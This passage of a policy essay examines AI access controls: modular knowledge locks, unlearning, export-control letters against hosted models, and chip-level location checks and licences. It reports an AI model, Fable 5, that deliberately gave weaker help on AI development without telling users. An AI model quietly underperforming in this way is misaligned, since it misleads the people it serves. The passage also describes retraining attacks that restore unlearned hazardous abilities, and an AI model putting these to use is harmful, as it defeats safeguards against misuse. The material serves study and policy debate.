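| El Feghali and colleagues, invented facts | 180 million | All 400 recalled with the key, none without | About 6% more training needed | No hidden facts recovered |

The model scored 0.77 on a locked topic, close to the 0.78 scored by a model that had never seen the topic. Both scores were high because general practice with language teaches a model most of what it needs for a children's story. Roland and colleagues also trained an 800-million-weight model on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, and GRAM again came close to matching the effect of leaving the data out. Their simulated attacker had only about 500,000 tokens per subject, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover more. In models of up to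 5 billion weights, the gap between locked and unlocked versions widened with size. However, a large model with its virology module off predicted virology text better than a small one did, so locking may leave more knowledge in a larger model even though its relative effect is greater.

These locks lower scores most in subjects close to the locked one. After the biology lock, Jin and colleagues traced 57–75% of the fall in general test scores to ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15% of the questions. The table also makes REX look slightly better than it is, because it compares two versions of the modified model. Qwen3.5 scored 82.4% on the general test before it was modified, so the public version lost about five points in all.

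The 42.8% figure was measured after further training. Jin and colleagues trained the complete model, with the removable experts still attached to absorb hazardous material, and took them out afterwards. This shows that a developer can keep improving its own model without undoing the lock. Someone who downloads the public version would train it without those experts, so the figure doesn't show what that person could recover. Even under the developer's own training, another model, Intern-S2, rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

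In tests by El Feghali and colleagues, attackers retrained the public model on half of the invented facts and recovered none of the other half. But nobody can deduce an invented person's salary from other facts, whereas a determined reader can relearn virology from published papers. The public model also learned the first half as fast as an ordinary model would. The key therefore seems better at protecting secrets than at stopping someone from acquiring a skill.

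Unlearning has the worst record. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports that in one case, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. It also reports that some unlearned models answer harmless questions badly when the questions contain words from the forbidden subject. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that several well-known methods all failed to prevent relearning. According to *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), a provider that keeps the weights can reapply unlearning with little compute after a customer fine-tunes the model, so the method is more useful behind an API. Unlearning for open weights has also made some progress. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), three rounds of retraining raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on hazardous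 biology from 26% to 51% after standard unlearning, but the score stayed at 26% with a newer method.

None of this establishes that locks would work in the strongest models. Anthropic collaborated on GRAM but has not applied it to any Claude model and may never do so, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary knowledge for any method to separate. A LessWrong discussion, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the possibility that a capable enough model will work out the missing knowledge for itself. Still, in July Anthropic named modular training among the promising ways to make open-weight models safer.

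### Four people and a biology lock

Suppose a provider has confined a model's knowledge of virology to one module. The provider switches the module on for anyone with a biosafety certificate, and shows everyone else a notice when a question requires the module.

A student asks why flu vaccines change every year and gets a good answer from the core model. The student also gets full help with statistics and essays, which a gate on the whole model might have denied. When the student asks how antibodies recognise a particular virus, the notice appears. But if Jin and colleagues' results apply here, the student will also get slightly worse answers to ordinary biology questions, without any notice.

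A virologist at a vaccine laboratory can upload a certificate to unlock a model's virology module without also unlocking its hacking abilities. This is better for the provider, and the virologist loses nothing.

Another virologist worked in a state laboratory until they published doubts about the government's account of an outbreak. The government then cancelled their certificate. The core model can still translate documents and draft letters to journalists, so the lock does much less harm than a ban would. But the scientist cannot get help with analysing the virus, which they need to challenge the official account. The manual approval that Wybitul proposes could solve this if the provider accepted old publications as evidence and the scientist dared to give their name.

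An official in the same government's health ministry has a valid certificate, because the ministry issues them. The module works perfectly for the official.

By applying one reasonable rule to all four, the provider has let a government decide which of its country's virologists are treated as legitimate, without the government having to give the provider an order.

### A lock fits any subject

The official might also want a say in which subjects get a module, and the method would allow it. In their story experiment, Roland and colleagues locked the first four topics in alphabetical order, including alien encounters and cultural traditions, and in a later run they locked twenty. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model. A ministry could use the same code to lock a model's knowledge of a massacre or a banned party.

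A censor would not need a complete list of the offending documents. When Roland and colleagues took the labels off half of their training data, removing GRAM's modules still cut the score on restricted subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. They suggest that a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs unlabelled text on its subject. This is useful in biosecurity, where no one can find every dangerous paper, and it is just as useful to a censor who can't find every article.

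Hidden locks make this worse. A refusal at least tells users that there is something to ask for, whereas a model without a module may answer fluently but badly. Users may conclude that AI is poor at the subject, and they won't appeal against a restriction they haven't noticed. Downloading the weights doesn't fully reveal the restriction either. El Feghali and colleagues' simple detector identified the rearrangeable components only roughly, and finding them would not reveal what the key unlocks.

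Anthropic ran a hidden restriction of this general kind in June 2026, although it did not use removable modules. Its new model Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this as a silent switch to a less capable model. But mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* reports that, according to the system card (the safety document published with the model), Fable 5 itself stayed in place and limited its own effectiveness. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but a user whose code came out badly could not tell whether the policy was the reason.

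Anthropic said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode the American lead in chips and the software that runs them, and noted that its terms forbid using the model to build competing AI systems. Security explains why Anthropic would stop Claude from optimising an adversary's chips. It is a much weaker reason for giving worse help to a researcher in an allied country, and a company that weakens its product for possible rivals needs a better reason than most. Within days of the release, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that API users would be told why. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

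Supporters of locks can fairly reply that developers don't have to keep them secret. Anthropic's reversal suggests that showing a notice is not technically hard, and a developer could list its locked subjects in a public register. Modular locks are also easier to inspect than some alternatives. An inspector with the weights could switch on each module, run the same questions on hundreds of subjects and see which answers improve. If the developer had instead filtered a subject out of the training data, the inspector would have no module to switch on, and a poor score on some country's history might only mean that the data had little about it to begin with.

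Testing through an API is harder. A provider can set modules separately for each account, so an auditor's account may have abilities that the dissident scientist's account lacks. Outside testers would need either ordinary accounts in many countries that the provider could not recognise as theirs, or a way to see the settings on real users' accounts.

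## The case for governments deciding who may use frontier models

Supporters of government control argue that AI developers can restrict access to their models but lack the government's intelligence about threats. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, may learn that somebody is preparing to attack American power stations long before any developer does. Supporters also argue that some abilities of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, work much like weapons, and that countries do not normally let an arms maker choose its foreign customers alone.

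### Why a state and not a company

The comparison between AI models and weapons is strongest for hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens advanced models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses and which many countries control under an agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement. But few households need a military-grade sensor, while a model that can write an exploit may also draft emails for millions of people. Restricting a whole model therefore deprives the public of far more than restricting a laser does.

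Supporters also distrust the companies' motives. Suppose a developer could earn $100 million by releasing a model a month early, but there is a 1% chance that criminals would use that month to cause $30 billion of damage. The expected damage is 0.01 × $30 billion = $300 million, three times the earnings. If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its expected cost is $30 million, and an early release looks profitable. A government that counted everybody's losses would make the developer wait.

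The numbers are invented, and they leave out the flaws that defenders could fix with an extra month of access. Officials' incentives also favor withholding models. An official who approves a model that later helps an attacker may have to explain it to Congress, but hardly anyone will blame an official for a hospital's unpatched computers because he held a model back. The NSA also spies on foreign computer systems, so it has some interest in flaws that nobody else has found.

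The last argument is that a government answers to voters for national defence and a developer does not. A government is also responsible for organisations that a developer might not want as customers, such as a small hospital that it doubts can handle a model securely. The US order of June 2026 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

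Even strong critics of the present US arrangement accept part of this case. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model and that another administration might have treated Anthropic's Mythos similarly.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that designation after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser. The tests measure only cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that was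 excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a new model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as security firms, which the developer and the government choose together.

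The 30 days end with the release to partners, not the public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners may have exclusive access to the model, or specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree about a partner. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the choice of partners could affect competition, because some companies would get the best models before their rivals.

Under one clause, nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that even without the clause, the president would have needed support from a statute to create such a requirement lawfully. The clause stops officials from citing this section as authority for a licence, but not from using their powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

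A security weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a reckless developer can stay out of it. Congressional Research Service analysts list this among the possible gaps, along with a definition that covers too few models and a review too short to find the risks. They add that government systems holding model details and cyber-threat data would attract attackers. Ropes & Gray expects participation to become less voluntary, since a company that stays out while its competitors take part may face informal pressure. Foreign developers have a further reason to hesitate, because they would be handing their models to an American intelligence agency.

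Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which addresses the opposite danger, that a company might cut off the government. It directs the military, the intelligence services and other security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a contract could not include OpenAI's usual right to suspend a customer at its sole discretion.

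The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. It bars security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. On paper, this limits what the agencies do with AI, but it does not set out how officials should decide which members of the public may use a model.

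### When a question to a model counts as an export

Export-control law gives the US government its main power to compel a developer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set out the details of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company needs a licence if the regulations cover the item, the transaction counts as an export, and a rule requires a licence for that item, destination or user.

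If an American company shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer in its Boston office, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to Brazil, because the engineer could carry the knowledge home. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign under this rule. The rule complicates companies' use of restricted AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for internal tools that pass requests to a restricted model, since a foreign employee might be using the model without knowing it.

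The government can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. A letter can arrive the same day officials become worried, which is valuable when a model is already online. However, other companies can't read the letter to learn how to comply.

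The letter that Anthropic received on 12 June required a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it: a power in the 2018 act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for worrying about those services, but says that using the regulation to cover every foreigner in the world is without precedent. The letter did not explain why foreigners with no connection to those services, such as a Canadian nurse, needed to lose access too.

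Lawyers also dispute whether using a hosted model is an export at all. The answer depends on what the foreign person receives.

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A developer sends a model's weights to a laboratory abroad | Very probably |
| A developer gives the weights to a foreign engineer in its US office | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Someone abroad sends a question to a hosted model and gets an answer | Disputed |
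| A foreign student in Texas does the same | Disputed, and only possible as a deemed export |
| A developer publishes the weights for anyone to download | Probably exempt, as published software |

The case against the government is that users receive only answers, not the model's weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule excluded merely potential access to a technology, and calls treating a model's reply as a release of the model "a considerable stretch".

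Congress has acted as though the bureau lacks the power to regulate remote access. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to grant it that power, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that existing controls did not apply to remote access. Latham & Watkins reported that the bill then awaited action in a Senate committee. The vote and Lawler's statement are good evidence of what legislators believed, but they were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent computing power, and a court could still decide that existing law already gives the bureau this power.

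One of the government's better arguments is that access may allow a user to extract part of the technology. Someone can ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. However, the law has already rejected a similar argument about compiled software, which deemed export rules do not cover even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

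The second argument is that an individual answer can be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised this possibility. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the letter's legal authority plausible but found the facts murky. The argument would suit an answer that explains how to build missile parts, but it fits the letter poorly, because the letter restricted the two models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make.

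The government could control models this way more openly. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in a temporary category of its control list. Every developer could then see whether its model was close to falling under the controls.

### What happened to encryption

The United States has tried before to keep widely useful software away from foreigners. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and for much of the 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell strong products at home but usually had to weaken them for foreign customers. A common export version used 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher used a network of computers to try the keys and broke one such message in about eight days.

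The controls also failed to contain the stronger versions. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

The courts weakened the controls without finally striking them down. Daniel Bernstein, who as a graduate student had wanted to publish an encryption program, persuaded a federal judge in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the judges had heard it.

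Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and foreign firms could sell it if American ones could not. According to a sponsored post published by ISACA, an association for information-security and audit professionals, the technology's economic value had made most of the restrictions increasingly hard to sustain by the early 2000s.

As the same post points out, AI differs from encryption mainly in that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn, whereas nobody could withdraw PGP from people who already had it. One programmer could also write an encryption program, while few foreign companies can afford to develop a substitute for a leading model. And a model that writes exploits is closer to a weapon than encryption, which was hard to present as one because it mostly protects its users.

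Open-weight models resemble PGP much more than hosted models do. The PGP precedent therefore gives little reason to expect controls on hosted models to fail at once, but it suggests these controls will matter less as open models catch up.

### What other governments claim

Britain has helped test American models before release. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, reports that the American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 in advance. Testing a model gives an ally information about it, but no part in deciding who may use it afterwards. The AI Track's *G7 AI Talks Put U.S. Model Access and China in Focus* reports that G7 leaders discussed a plan for trusted access to advanced American models at a June meeting in France, while Europe and Canada pushed harder for their own technology.

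China has considered restrictions as well. In July Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including open-weight models and some not yet released. In *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), Trivium China thought that Beijing wanted a control like the one Washington was building. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* pointed out that restrictions could undermine China's pitch that its open models help poorer countries develop.

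A formal proposal followed on 16 October. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft covers 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. The ministry said the measures would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

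The draft is milder than the July talks suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through APIs. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that websites and apps would also be exempt. The same account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

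China would restrict the transfer of a model but let foreigners use it online, whereas the American letter restricted online use. The Chinese rule makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology at home. It is less convincing as protection against misuse, because a foreign criminal could still use the hosted model, although the Chinese provider could monitor the account and close it. The draft's parameter threshold is crude, but it has one advantage over the American order: developers can check whether their models cross it, whereas they cannot calculate their models' scores on a classified test.

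### Criteria that outsiders cannot see

American critics on the left and right object that security reasoning has moved the decision to a few officials whose criteria nobody else can read. Ropes & Gray notes that the classified benchmark will not go through the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed it.

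The critics fear different things. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries more that a company that can't earn anything from a model until officials approve it may agree to demands that have little to do with safety, perhaps including demands about what the model may say. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) suggests that the problem is confusion, and says the administration itself does not seem to know what standards a developer would have to meet.

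The administration's published reply is mostly in the order and the White House memorandum. Under the order, participation is voluntary and developers need no licence. The memorandum says that trust in the military rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. Officials can also fairly argue that publishing the tests would help attackers.

The claim that the scheme is voluntary is weaker because a developer that declines the government's request knows the Commerce Department can restrict its model by letter. The democratic argument has some force, since voters can remove a president but have never chosen the head of an AI company. But voters can't judge decisions they never hear about, and a president is responsible for so much that few people will base their vote on how officials picked trusted partners.

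The argument for secrecy is the best supported part of the reply, but it justifies hiding much less than the administration has hidden. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the detailed tests secret but publish a simpler threshold, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether they are under review. Publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners would reveal even less to an attacker. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework.

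People can support a government veto without supporting this version of it, because a veto could be set out in a law that developers can read before they begin training a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft law that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The Center for American Progress proposes letting a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

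## The case for controls built into AI chips

A government that restricts AI by law relies on companies and their customers to obey. Suppose it lets an American company sell 10,000 AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia on condition that the buyer doesn't resell them. If the buyer ships them to Shenzhen, they will work just as well there, and the seller may never find out. Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms want the chip itself to enforce the conditions, by reporting its location or what it is running, or by ceasing to work when the owner breaks them.

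### Why chips

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its case on the fact that each chip is in only one place, whereas people can copy data, code and weights. It cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies essential machines. A rule for these chips could leave phones, cars and laptops alone. It would also affect the use of large open-weight models, which developers cannot restrict access to after release but which still need powerful chips to serve many users.

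Better information about chips might also make export controls narrower. If American officials suspect that smugglers are routing chips through a third country, they may restrict sales to everyone there. With a reliable location check, an honest buyer in that country could show that it still has its chips. For anyone worried about political control, this is probably the best argument for the technology, because officials could rely on evidence about particular chips instead of a rule about nationality. O'Gara and colleagues concede that a government might need extremely high confidence before it rolled back existing controls, so the more realistic benefit is that it would impose fewer new ones.

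The most ambitious use of these controls is in verifying treaties. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing used to train any one model. Neither would let the other's inspectors read its code or weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for checking compliance without that access. During training, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights and records its hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the snapshot. Inspectors later collect these records from a sample of chips. The developer then proves, on a computer cluster that both sides trust, that its account of the training matches the records. This lets the inspectors check the account without getting a copy of the model. Nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

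### A location check, step by step

The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and keeps a matching public key that anyone can use to verify the chip's signature. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server verifies the signature and records how long the round trip took. Because the number is new each time, a cheat can't reuse an old reply.

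No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. If the round trip took t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

distance = 300,000 × t / 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away, even if the signal travels at the full speed of light. Light in ordinary optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km. The real distance is probably shorter still, because the chip takes time to sign and cables rarely run straight. But only 1,500 km is a firm limit, since a cheat could send the signal part of the way by radio, at nearly the full speed of light.

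The usefulness of the result depends on where the server is. Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. The chip might still be in Jakarta or Bangkok instead of Malaysia. The same reply to a server in Seoul would be nearly useless, because Beijing and Shanghai are both within 1,000 km. A reply to Seoul would have to arrive in about 2.5 milliseconds to rule out the Chinese mainland.

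An owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. A slow reply is poor evidence of smuggling, because a congested network can also cause one. Using several servers narrows down the location, since the chip must lie where the circles around them all overlap. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. TechSpot cites Tim Fist, a former engineer, who expects the method to identify the country, which is usually what an export licence depends on.

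The check proves only that something with the chip's secret key was near the server at that moment. If somebody extracted the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could reply while the chip ran in China. Even a reply from the chip itself doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

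### Attestation, meters and licences

Remote attestation lets an outside verifier check what software a chip is running. When the chip starts, built-in code checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. The chip then computes a hash of the software it has loaded, signs it and sends it to the verifier, who compares it with a list of approved programs. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, already has the basic parts, because customers who rent chips want proof that the cloud company can't read their data. Ansari considers the technology better suited to single chips than to the thousands in a large training run. Attestation also can't show that a program's purpose is harmless, since the same training software could produce a model of protein folding or one of missile flight.

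Usage metering counts how much arithmetic a chip performs. The H100 has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner who can alter the firmware might alter the count. A stronger design called FlexHEG adds a second processor in a sealed enclosure, which monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. If someone breaks the seal, the processor erases its secrets and can blow tiny fuses that disable the chip permanently. Ansari reports an estimate that developing on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years, and getting enough of the new chips into use another 4 years. A project that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

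A chip licence is a signed message that permits the chip to run until a certain date or for a certain amount of computing. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory, then counts down the time or computing allowed. If a new licence doesn't arrive before this runs out, the chip slows down or stops. In one scheme, it falls to 1% of its normal performance. In another, by the researcher James Petrie, about 10,000 small security blocks each control an essential piece of the chip, so disabling one block wouldn't restore the whole chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers add protection against people who read secrets from a chip's power use.

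These controls have some commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays for them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chipmakers could also use hardware controls to enforce their own terms, for instance against customers who link cheap gaming chips together to train AI. This use would have little to do with safety, but it would help a chipmaker protect the price of its data-centre chips.

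### Limits on linking, and several signatures

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly. A linking limit would give each chip full-speed connections only to an approved group and slow connections to everything else. One proposal limits the slow connections to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The chips could encrypt their connections and share keys only within the group. Owners could still run many existing models but would struggle to train a frontier one.

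However, developers are learning to train models over slower connections. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One project synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. These models are small by frontier standards, so limits on linking chips would still make a difference today, though perhaps not for long.

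A chip with a multi-party design would check for signatures from several organisations before starting a large training run or accepting a new rule. The design resembles the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. The chip would store each party's public key and count the valid signatures. Nobody has built a prototype, and the designers haven't settled who should hold the keys or what happens when one holder doesn't respond.

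### Readiness and power

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Most of those available today, such as cloud billing records, physical inspections and export controls, work outside the chip. The table lists the mechanisms inside the chip from most to least ready.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in software | Near-term | Learn roughly where a chip is |
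| Remote attestation | Near-term with existing features; needs research to withstand a hostile owner | Learn what a chip is running |
| Usage metering | Needs research | Learn how much computing a chip has done, or halt it at a cap |
| Expiring licence | Needs research | Slow or disable a chip by not renewing |
| Linking limits on the chip | Speculative | Prevent large clusters but leave single chips working |
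| Several parties' signatures | Speculative | Authorise training or change rules, but only with other parties |

Location checks give a single operator the least power, followed in increasing order by attestation, metering, limits on linking chips together, and expiring licences, which amount to remote disabling. The mechanisms that are ready are therefore the weak ones, which should reassure people who fear an off switch. But the expiring licence is closer to working than the scheme for sharing control of it, so a government that required licences as soon as engineers could build them would probably hold the keys alone.

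A system that makes chips report their location would need little change to disable them. Once a chip needs a licence, the licensing office can require proof of its location before each renewal. Ansari describes a proposal for this, called region locking, which would disable any chip whose location can't be verified. If a broken undersea cable prevented verification, a data centre that had followed every rule might stop working.

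### Chip tracking in Congress

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, originally wanted to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting. Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned a bill to do both. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a claim from two sources that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft.

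In May 2025, four Democrats, including Foster, and four Republicans, including Bill Huizenga, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Congress. The draft did not require the boot lock. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it exempted consumer hardware, banned features that could disable a chip without due process, and left more invasive measures such as throttling for later study.

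In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. Under the main provisions, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, a way of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Commerce could choose software, hardware or periodic inspections. It would also have to make a rule for reporting failed checks and signs of tampering. It could require stronger mechanisms later, perhaps four years after the bill became law.

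Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly criticizes the inspections because owners who know when an inspector is coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason.

In June Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding a version of the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. By July legislators were trying to attach the act and two related bills on chip exports. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed. Negotiators had not released the final text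 by 4 December, so outsiders could not check whether it kept the ban on disabling chips without due process.

On 30 November, before Congress acted, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It will also appoint a compliance chief who reports to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). A neocloud that disputes a location reading will presumably have to take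 it up with Nvidia, since the requirement is company policy and no statute yet provides an appeal.

### Kill switches and suspected back doors

Nvidia had long resisted anything that looked like remote control. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or back doors (hidden ways into a system) and should never have them. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would look for any entrance that Washington demanded. The argument is strong against an off switch, because anyone who stole the licensing key or broke into the licensing office could threaten every data centre that depended on the licences.

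The objection to back doors and kill switches is much weaker against a location check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a check based on signal delay needs neither, and attributes Nvidia's opposition to fear of losing foreign customers' trust. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's engineers told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop"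 and says prototypes already run on H100s. After Nvidia's November announcement, it is hard to argue that country-level checks are infeasible, although nobody has yet shown how well they work against determined smugglers.

China's government has treated tracking and back doors as one problem. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for Chinese buyers under the American rules of the time. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking but published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that one existed. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

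The accusation about the H20 looks unfounded, but the worry about later chips is reasonable. An American congressman had publicly proposed chips that would not start without a valid licence, and a foreign buyer can't easily check what is inside a chip with 80 billion transistors. Ansari expects other importing countries to object, because remote disabling would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over everyone else's infrastructure. Such fears also give China more reason to build its own chips, and if it succeeds, American hardware rules will apply to fewer of the world's data centres.

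### The Clipper chip

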